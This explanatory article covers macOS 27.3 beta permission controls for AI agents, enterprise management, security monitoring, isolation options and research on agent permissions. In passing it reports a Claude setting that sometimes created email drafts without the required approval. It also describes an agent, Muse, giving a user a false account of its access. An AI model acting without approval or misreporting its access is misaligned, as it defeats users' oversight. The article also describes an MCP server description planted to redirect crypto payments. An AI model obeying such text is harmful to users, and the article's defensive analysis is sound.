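Apple says the indicator appears when one app controls another through System & App Protection Override. Viticci, relying on a tester's screenshot, describes a broader feature, a permanent menu bar list of the apps that have Full Disk Access. The two accounts may refer to different parts of the same menu. If Apple's description is complete, an agent that copies Mail's files without opening Mail won't trigger the indicator.

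Testers on Reddit complained that they couldn't dismiss the indicator. One found it especially annoying for window managers, small utilities that arrange other apps' windows and may run all day. The complaint also matters for security, because people who always see the indicator for a harmless utility may not check it when an agent starts operating their email.

### What beta 3 added

Apple released the third beta to developers in late November, about two weeks after the second, as appgefahren reported, and to public testers a day later. In this beta, the plus button shows the apps that have recently asked for Full Disk Access or Accessibility, according to TecnoAndroid. Users still can't drag an app into the list. The beta also removed some hidden settings that let testers turn off parts of the new protections.

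Private Folders now works for Mail and Messages. Pplware reports that when an app asks for access to either folder, macOS shows how many emails or messages it contains and how old the earliest ones are. The prompt warns that the app could read, change, delete and export all of them, including future ones. Network volumes and removable disks have their own prompts.

The number helps users see how much access they would be granting. Someone who wants an agent to find one dentist's name may hesitate when they learn that the folder contains 90,000 messages going back to 2014.

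### Which apps belong under Accessibility

A screen reader has to work in any window its user opens, so it can't be limited to a few apps chosen in advance. Users of agents and other automation tools can often name the apps a task requires, so it makes sense for Apple to keep these tools out of the Accessibility setting.

The difference is less obvious in System Settings. Tsai found that the Accessibility page in beta 2 still described apps that can "control apps as if they were you". If that setting still gives an app control of the whole Mac, an agent's developer could bypass the narrower choices by telling users to turn it on. Apple hasn't explained what would prevent this.

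### Backup apps, assistive apps and known apps

Developers can request new entitlements for disk backup apps that use Full Disk Access and for assistive apps that use Accessibility. A new installation of an app with one of these entitlements behaves as it did before macOS 27.3. For now, apps that Apple already knows keep the old behaviour without an entitlement. Apple has promised more details.

These entitlements apparently don't grant access by themselves. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, cites Apple's rule that no app can get Full Disk Access through an entitlement or its own code. The new entitlements therefore seem to keep the older, simpler way of granting access.

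The exemption makes sense for a backup program, which can't do its job if it skips protected folders. Many other established utilities fall outside both categories. Moren's list for his Mac mini includes SpamSieve, which filters junk mail, and KnockKnock, a security tool from Objective-See. He wondered whether Apple needs a programme for trusted developers. Such utilities could then run without the warnings, but OpenAI and Meta would presumably apply too.

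### Agents that are already installed

The new rules apply only to new requests, and existing grants remain valid. If a user gave an agent Full Disk Access in September 2026, the agent will keep it after the update to 27.3 without the user having to confirm any of the new warnings. IBTimes Australia points out that these users will have to review their settings themselves.

Apple had good reason to keep existing grants. Cancelling them would have stopped backups on many Macs, and some people who rely on a screen reader would have had to turn it back on without its help. But the update will help people less the more access they granted before the warnings existed. Removing an agent's old grant and adding the agent again should bring up the new choices, since macOS would then treat it as a new request.

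### Whether the new grants are narrow enough

The biggest improvement is that users don't have to grant as much access at once. In macOS 27.2, an agent that operates Mail can also operate Messages. The table shows what each choice in the 27.3 betas allows.

| What the user approves | What the agent can reach | What macOS still doesn't limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Messages folder | Every conversation stored in it | Which conversations the agent reads, and whether it changes or deletes them |
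| Control of Mail | Whatever Mail can display or do | Whether the agent reads, sends or deletes email |
| Control of all apps | Whatever any app can display or do | Which apps the agent uses |
| Full Disk Access | Nearly all protected files | Which files the agent reads, changes or deletes |

Users should choose apps carefully, because an agent allowed to control only Terminal could still reach far more than that choice suggests if Terminal has Full Disk Access.

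How well the limits work also depends on agents' developers. Apple isn't changing its programming interfaces, according to IBTimes Australia, but an app built to expect full access may fail when it can only use one folder. Viticci thinks agents could gain users if Meta and OpenAI support the limits, which would reassure people who don't trust these companies with a whole Mac. A company could instead refuse to start its agent until the user grants full access.

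### Grants that have no end

Apple hasn't added an expiry date, so an agent with permanent access to a folder keeps it until the user removes that access. The beta 3 prompt does at least mention future messages.

The option to be asked every time comes closer to tying access to a task. It could have stopped the agent in the earlier example, which got Full Disk Access on Monday to find an invoice, from reading email for Friday's summary while the user was at lunch. It isn't clear whether macOS would ask once per task, each time the agent starts, or before every click. Mynavi describes the option only for controlling other apps, but Apple's wording is general enough to include files.

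If macOS prompts too often, people will probably switch to permanent access. One prompt per task would be much more useful, but TCC has never tracked when an agent's task begins or ends.

### Programs that the agent starts

Apple has not said how the folder limits, the choice of target apps, the repeated prompts or the indicator treat child processes.

If macOS keeps checking the responsible process, a tool started by an agent will have the same limits as the agent's app. This would reduce the harm a malicious package could do. If the user has approved only the Downloads folder and one project for a terminal, a package running under it couldn't copy Mail's files. But it could still read SSH keys and use everything the user had approved for the terminal.

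Microsoft is developing a different approach for Windows 11. Shivam reported in October 2026 that an agent will be able to run under its own account instead of the user's, with little access at first. Microsoft also plans to run MCP servers under a separate agent account, where they can't reach the user's files, settings or credentials without approval. This addresses inherited access more directly than anything in the macOS 27.3 betas.

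### Whether users will understand what they approve

The old Full Disk Access switch showed little about its consequences. The new screens list them, and the user has to confirm each one. This makes it much harder to grant everything by accident or to forget having done so. In a dispute like the one over Muse, an unnoticed grant of Full Disk Access would therefore be less likely.

Nobody has yet published a test of whether the screens change what people choose. Viticci expects experienced users to click through what he calls "scare sheets". Moren, however, began to question each request as Apple added more controls over the years, and he now refuses by default, though he admits he is hardly an average user.

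The warnings describe the permission, not the app. They look equally alarming whether the developer is careful or careless, so people who see them for every useful app may stop taking them seriously. They also can't show whether an agent will follow instructions planted in an email. IBTimes Australia notes that prompt injection remains a risk under the new rules.

### Tsai on confusing settings

Tsai had expected one setting for reading data and another for controlling apps, but found that both pages describe control. The Automation page uses the same word for a different permission. Apple had also announced a "single method" of granting permissions by selecting the requesting app from a list, but Tsai couldn't find the list. He had hoped an app could ask for everything it needs in one dialog, instead of sending users to separate pages for Automation, Accessibility and folders.

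Apple chose the name System & App Protection Override so that users would realise they are bypassing protections built into the system and its apps, according to UA.News' *Apple announces new access settings for Mac*, which relays a TechCrunch report. That justifies an alarming name, but it doesn't explain why three pages use "control" in overlapping ways. The name also fits badly when a user allows an agent to operate only Mail. Beta 3 may have fixed the missing list, since its plus button now shows the apps that have requested access.

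### Steinberger on unattended agents

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, had wanted fewer alerts so that agents could work on a Mac without "constant babysitting", but beta 2 showed more. He wrote that he couldn't leave an agent to build iPhone apps on his Mac, even though it had no data to protect.

Apple says it shows the warnings so that people understand the risk to their data before they grant access. This reason is weak for an empty Mac set aside for an agent. But macOS can't rely on an agent's claim that a Mac contains nothing valuable, and a developer's Mac may hold credentials even if it holds no email. Since beta 3 can count the messages in a folder, Apple could perhaps show a milder warning when there are none.

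A permanent grant should let an agent work unattended after setup, although Steinberger's complaint suggests that beta 2 didn't make this easy. The option to ask every time won't suit a job that runs overnight.

### Developers who want smaller permissions

Other developers accept that Apple needs to protect data but object that it has added warnings when they needed narrower permissions. An article on the German site iFun, *macOS 27.3*, collects their proposals, which include read-only access to files, permissions that expire after a set time, and a way to exclude certain folders altogether. They also suggest letting an app declare in advance which folders it needs, so that the user doesn't have to pick each one.

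A file search tool, for example, may have to request access to the contents of files even if it needs only their names and locations to build its index. Similarly, an app that needs only window titles may have to request Screen Recording, and one that needs only a particular keyboard shortcut may have to request Input Monitoring.

So far, Apple has responded by encouraging users to approve only the folders and apps a task requires. This helps if the search tool's user keeps everything in two folders, but not if the tool has to index the whole Mac. All the proposals are compatible with Apple's stated aim of informed decisions, and users would understand a request for file names alone more easily than a request for everything. An agent with read-only access could still leak email but couldn't delete an archive by mistake.

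### Apple's own assistant

Viticci also has some sympathy for the argument that the warnings are convenient for Apple. Its own assistant, Siri AI, has comparable access to the user's data but doesn't go through the same approval process or appear in the Full Disk Access list. In macOS 27.3, Siri AI will also be able to perform more complex actions in Messages and manage files and folders.

Apple's October statement was about developers whose apps expose data without users fully understanding it. Mac owners already have to trust Apple, which wrote the software that enforces every permission, so a warning about Siri AI would protect them less than a warning about an unfamiliar developer's agent. But Siri AI also reads text that other people wrote, and an instruction planted in that text could mislead it too. Users deciding what to let it do would benefit from the same list of powers they now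 see for ChatGPT.

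## Managing, monitoring and isolating agents on a Mac

The new screens in macOS 27.3 help one person decide which permissions to grant on one Mac. An organisation with several hundred Macs can use device management to make some of these decisions before an employee first opens an agent.

### What an organisation can grant

An administrator puts the decisions into a configuration profile, a file of settings that the management service installs on each Mac. An entry for TCC identifies a program by its bundle identifier or path, gives its code requirement, and allows or denies a permission. According to Apple, this works only on Macs that are supervised, a status that gives an organisation more control over its computers. If two profiles conflict, macOS applies the stricter setting.

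A profile can't settle every permission, as the table shows.

| Permission | What the organisation can do | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access | Allow or deny it | Nothing |
| Automation for a particular pair of apps | Allow or deny it | Nothing |
| Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders | Allow or deny access | Nothing |
| Accessibility, up to macOS 26 | Allow or deny it | Nothing |
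| Accessibility, from macOS 27 | Suggest it | Whether to accept it and keep it on |
| Screen Recording and Input Monitoring | Deny them, or let users without administrator rights approve them | Whether to allow them |
| Camera and microphone | Deny them, or from macOS 27 suggest them | Whether to allow them |

Apple's documentation is inconsistent about Automation and the three folders. Apple states in its general guide to privacy settings that device management can't restrict Automation or Files & Folders, but its page about the profile has entries for both. The profile page is more specific, so it is probably the one to follow.

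Kandji, which makes device management software, explains the limited options for managing Screen Recording and Input Monitoring. An Apple sample profile lets users without administrator rights approve both permissions for Terminal. A company that copied this profile would let any employee grant them to Terminal, and therefore to whatever an agent runs there.

These limits make it harder for an employer to record employees' screens and keystrokes without their knowledge. An employer can still give an agent Full Disk Access without a prompt, and users can't change that decision, according to Iru's *Create a privacy preferences policy control pppc library item*. System Settings may also show this access incorrectly. In *Full Disk access permission showed not correctly on some macOS*, a developer describes an app that had working Full Disk Access from a profile. System Settings showed the app's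 switch as off on some Macs but not others, and restarting made no difference.

### The Accessibility change in macOS 27

A profile used to be able to grant Accessibility permission without involving the user. Apple deprecated this in macOS 26.2 and removed it in macOS 27, according to *WWDC26 app management updates*, which describes macOS 27 before its release. The replacement is a declaration, a newer kind of management setting, in which the organisation suggests permissions for a particular app.

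When the user first opens the app, macOS shows a single prompt with the organisation's name, its reason for the request and all the suggested permissions. If the user clicks Allow, the default button, macOS applies the whole list. If they click Not Now, the app has to ask for each permission in the usual way. Users can change the permissions later, according to Apple's *AppSettings*.

The declaration covers Accessibility, Bluetooth, the camera, dictation, the local network, location and the microphone. It doesn't cover Full Disk Access, Screen Recording or Input Monitoring. On the Mac, it works only for apps built with AppKit, Apple's standard toolkit for apps with windows.

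The AppKit requirement caused trouble for companies whose security software runs in the background. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a developer pointed out that such a program has no window and users never open it, so there is no point at which macOS would show the prompt. An Apple engineer replied that the change was deliberate, although it seemed to have broken several established ways of managing Macs.

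The developer's team then tested the fifth beta of macOS 27. The old profile installed normally and looked valid. macOS applied its Full Disk Access entry but ignored its Accessibility entry. An administrator who checked only that the profile was present would have wrongly concluded that the software had both permissions.

The replacement also had faults. In *AppSettings DDM is not working as expected to enable the accessibility permission*, administrators testing August betas report that after they clicked Allow, the Accessibility switch came on for about a second, then went off, and the old prompt appeared. According to the logs, macOS had granted Accessibility but still refused the separate permission to send synthetic clicks and keystrokes. In September, an administrator in the thread that dmccluskey started no longer saw the extra prompts on macOS 27.2, but still saw them on Macs newly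 enrolled with macOS 27. Another shared instructions for setting up the declaration in Jamf Pro, a management product.

Administrators also object to the new rule itself. One complains in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta* that employees can now switch off Accessibility for the software meant to stop them leaking company files, and asks Apple for a way to lock Accessibility, Screen Recording and Input Monitoring on company Macs.

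That request is reasonable for security software, which can't work if the person it monitors can disable it. For an AI agent, Apple's new rule is better, because the person whose conversations are on the screen can refuse to let the agent operate their apps. Oddly, though, an administrator can still give the same agent access to every email on the disk without asking that person. The warnings in macOS 27.3 may not help, because an app with a managed grant doesn't need to make a new request.

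### Blocking a whole program

The declaration can also control which programs run. An administrator can list approved programs, forbidden programs or both. If there is a list of approved programs, macOS blocks nearly everything else except its own components. If a program is on both lists, macOS blocks it.

A rule based on a developer's team identifier applies to everything that developer signs, so a company that blocked OpenAI's identifier would block both ChatGPT and Codex. An administrator can also approve one exact build by its code directory hash, a fingerprint of the program's code. This would stop an altered version, but the administrator would have to approve every update.

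As with permissions, a company that approves Node also approves every script it runs, including a malicious package.

### What security software can see

Since macOS 15.4, security software can receive an event when someone grants or withdraws a TCC permission. The event comes from Endpoint Security, the part of macOS that notifies approved security programs of activity such as a program starting. Developers previously had to extract this from TCC's debugging log, whose format Apple could change at any time.

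Objective-See tested the event on a beta of macOS 15.4 by giving Full Disk Access to its own malware scanner, KnockKnock. The table shows what macOS reported.

| Field | Reported value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Service | `SystemPolicyAllFiles` | Full Disk Access |
| Identity | `com.objective-see.KnockKnock` | The app that received the permission |
| Type of change | Modify | TCC changed an existing record |
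| Instigator | `SecurityPrivacyExtension` | The program that made the change, here the privacy page of System Settings |
| Responsible process | None | The app whose activity led to the change, when macOS supplies it |
| Decision | Allowed | KnockKnock may use the permission |
| Reason | User set | The user changed it in System Settings |

Objective-See had expected "create" instead of "modify" because the KnockKnock scanner was new, but TCC may already have stored a refusal when it first tried to read a protected file. When Objective-See withdrew the permission, macOS sent the same event with the decision "denied".

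The responsible process appeared in another test. When Objective-See opened TextEdit, Apple's simple text editor, macOS gave the app access to iCloud data. The instigator was an iCloud service, and the responsible process was TextEdit.

A company could use the event to alert its security team whenever an agent gains Full Disk Access or Accessibility permission. But the event arrives after the change, so security software can't use it to refuse a grant. Software that receives the event needs an entitlement from Apple, root privileges and Full Disk Access, which makes it another valuable target for attackers.

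Objective-See found several gaps, some of which Apple may have closed since the beta:

- When a piece of malware called JokerSpy checked for Accessibility from the command line, the event named only Terminal. A tool that an agent runs in Terminal would probably be just as hard to identify.
- That event gave "user set" as the reason, although the malware had only checked the permission and no user had changed it.
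- When TCC refused another program's attempt to capture the screen without showing a prompt, macOS sent no event.
- Apple's own programs with built-in permissions also caused no event.

The event also doesn't show how a program uses a permission it already has. In the earlier example, the agent got Full Disk Access on Monday to find an invoice, then read email on Friday for the weekly summary. Security software would receive an event on Monday but not on Friday, and it wouldn't receive one if an attacker used the same grant.

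Other Endpoint Security events can fill part of this gap by reporting which programs start and which files they open. In the screen capture test, one of these events showed the command and the name of the picture it was meant to save. The system log also records individual TCC decisions, and Apple suggests watching it to find out which app is responsible for a prompt. An investigator could therefore show that a tool started by an agent had opened the Messages database, but would still have to ask the user whether that was part of the task.

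### Keeping the agent away from the data

Isolation reduces what an agent can reach, even if nobody notices it misbehaving. The table compares three ways to isolate an agent, assuming the user doesn't give it an administrator's password.

| | Separate user account | Virtual machine with one shared folder | Dedicated Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's existing files | Shared folders, and perhaps external disks | The shared folder | Only what the user copies or syncs to it |
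| Email and messages | Those the user signs in to in that account | Those the user signs in to inside the virtual machine | Those the user signs in to on that Mac |
| Online services | Any whose password, key or browser login the agent has | The same | The same |
| Other devices on the home or office network | Usually | Usually | Usually, unless the user puts it on a separate network |
| Permissions from the user's main account | System-wide ones still apply | They don't apply inside it | They don't apply |

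**A separate account** is free and isolates the agent mainly through Unix permissions. It should be a standard account, because an agent with administrator rights may be able to bypass those permissions. If the terminal has Full Disk Access, it keeps that access in the separate account, so the agent could read any mail stored there.

**A virtual machine** is a simulated computer that runs its own operating system inside an app. If it runs macOS, it has its own copy of TCC, and even an agent with every permission there can operate only the apps inside it. However, if the user shares a folder from the real Mac without making it read-only, the agent can change or delete the folder's contents. It can also leave altered code there that the user might later run on the real Mac.

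This protection depends on the software that separates the virtual machine from the Mac. In July 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Claude неожиданно получил полный доступ к Mac* reported that researchers had found that Claude Cowork's local virtual machine failed to confine the agent to its shared folder. According to the article, Anthropic acknowledged the problem and made cloud sessions the default, but issued no fix for local sessions.

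**A dedicated Mac** provides the clearest separation. Engadget reports that people buying Macs for agents have contributed to this year's shortage of Mac minis. But a second computer doesn't protect the user's messages if it holds them too, as Jason Aten's Mac mini did when he tried Muse on it. An agent's Mac should have its own Apple Account and email address, and the user can forward only the messages a task requires.

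Isolation also can't protect credentials that the agent needs for its work. A coding agent that publishes changes to a company's repository needs a key to that repository wherever it runs. A key that expires and works for only one project would limit the damage if someone stole it.

Pirch and colleagues describe projects, such as Nvidia's NemoClaw, that put an existing agent inside a restricted environment because adding security to a finished agent is difficult. Planted text could still mislead an agent inside NemoClaw, but the restricted environment limits what the agent can do next.

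### AgentBound: permissions for each tool

If an agent's tools all run in the same account or virtual machine, each can still reach whatever the others can. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) instead gives each MCP server its own permissions.

The researchers began with 16 uses of agents described in 11 papers and matched them to Android permissions. They then compared the result with TCC, which they consider one of the most rigorous and best documented permission models for desktop computers. They dropped permissions for phone hardware, merged similar ones, and added permissions that desktop tools need, including access to the clipboard and to environment variables (settings that often contain access keys).

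AgentBound works in three steps:

1. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet.
2. When the server starts, the user approves the details, such as a particular folder as read-only and a particular web address.
3. The server runs in a container, an isolated environment created with the software Docker, which blocks access to everything else.

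In the earlier example of a coding agent in Terminal, AgentBound would have restricted the altered PDF package to the folder approved for its server, even if Terminal had Full Disk Access. Unlike Full Disk Access, AgentBound also distinguishes reading from writing and limits network connections. But it doesn't include a permission for controlling other apps, so it suits a tool that searches manuals better than one that clicks in Mail.

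To find out whether AI could write the manifests, the researchers had OpenAI's models examine the code of 296 popular servers. According to the manifests, 83.1% of the servers needed outgoing network access, 74.1% needed to read files and 49.3% needed to write them.

The researchers then asked the developers of 96 servers to check the results, but 74% didn't reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% seems to come from 17 developers who accepted their manifest and four who rejected it, so it is a rough figure. In a more informative check, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand, and the AI's versions agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 decisions, or about 96%. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would stop part of a server from working but wouldn't expose anything extra.

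The researchers also tested AgentBound against malicious servers. They wrote one that tried to steal an SSH key, and it failed once AgentBound restricted its access to files. The rest came from two public collections. AgentBound blocked nine attacks by these servers, including one in which a maps server secretly sent its requests to an attacker's address.

AgentBound couldn't stop attacks that stayed within the approved limits. For example, a server that reported the time had a description containing instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with another tool. That tool was allowed to make payments, so AgentBound didn't block them. A flaw in Docker could also let a server escape its container.

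On a MacBook Pro, the protection added roughly 150 to 300 milliseconds to server startup and an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each operation. Users are more likely to notice the approvals than these delays.

### Whether users can take permissions back

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set limits for agents. They also tested five commercial products in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes.

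The 21 proposals mainly aimed to ask users for few decisions, define the rules formally, and enforce them with predictable code instead of another AI model's judgement. None achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions.

The commercial agents were generally better at this, but Claude Cowork was an exception. Once a user had given it access to a folder, the researchers found no way to withdraw that access in the app. A new session started without access, but an old session stayed in the history and still had access when reopened. The only remedies they found were to use any operating system controls that applied or to remove the app.

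The researchers also found settings that gave users less control than they appeared to. They set the Claude chatbot to require approval for creating email drafts, but it sometimes created one without approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would expect to be asked first. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, where it could use Gmail without the approvals required in an ordinary chat.

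These products change often, so individual faults may have been fixed. The tests still give users good reason to check that withdrawing a permission has worked by repeating the same task, as the researchers did.

### Reviewing one Mac

Priya, a designer at a small company, has tried several agents on her work Mac, which runs macOS 27.2. The permissions she has already granted will stay valid after she updates to 27.3, so she will still need to review them herself.

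She first lists the grants in Privacy & Security under Full Disk Access, Device Control and Data Access, Screen & System Audio Recording, Input Monitoring, Remote Desktop, Automation, and Files & Folders. She then checks the company's profiles under General and Device Management, because the privacy lists may not show managed grants correctly. Finally, she checks each agent's own settings for connected services and saved approvals.

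Next to each grant she writes the task that needs it now. If she can't name one, she withdraws the grant.

| Program | Permission | Current need | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Full Disk Access | None, since she no longer uses the backup script it was for | Turn off |
| ChatGPT | Full Disk Access | None, since she tried the Messages plugin only once | Turn off |
| ChatGPT | Device Control and Data Access | Operates her design app most days | Keep |
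| ChatGPT | Screen Recording | Checks her layouts | Keep |
| node | Device Control and Data Access | Unknown, probably a tool she tested in June | Turn off |
| Backup program | Full Disk Access | Backs up the Mac every night | Keep |
| Company security software | Full Disk Access from a profile, although its switch looks off | Required by her employer | Ask the administrator |

ChatGPT can still read her messages through the Messages window. Once macOS 27.3 is out, she can narrow this access by removing ChatGPT's control permission and adding it again only for the design app.

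After turning off the other switches, Priya quits the agents and restarts the Mac, which should also end most access left over from Open dialogs. She deletes old agent sessions that she no longer needs. Then she checks the result:

1. In Terminal, she tries to list the folder where Mail keeps its files. macOS should refuse.
2. She asks ChatGPT to search her message history through the plugin. She judges by whether any messages come back, not by ChatGPT's account of what it can access, since Muse gave Aten a false one.
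3. She asks ChatGPT to adjust a layout, which should still work.
4. She uses her other tools as normal. If one fails because it relied on the "node" entry, she can find out which tool it is before deciding whether to trust it.

The next morning she checks last night's backup for a recent email, because a backup program that has lost Full Disk Access may skip Mail's files and still appear to have finished.
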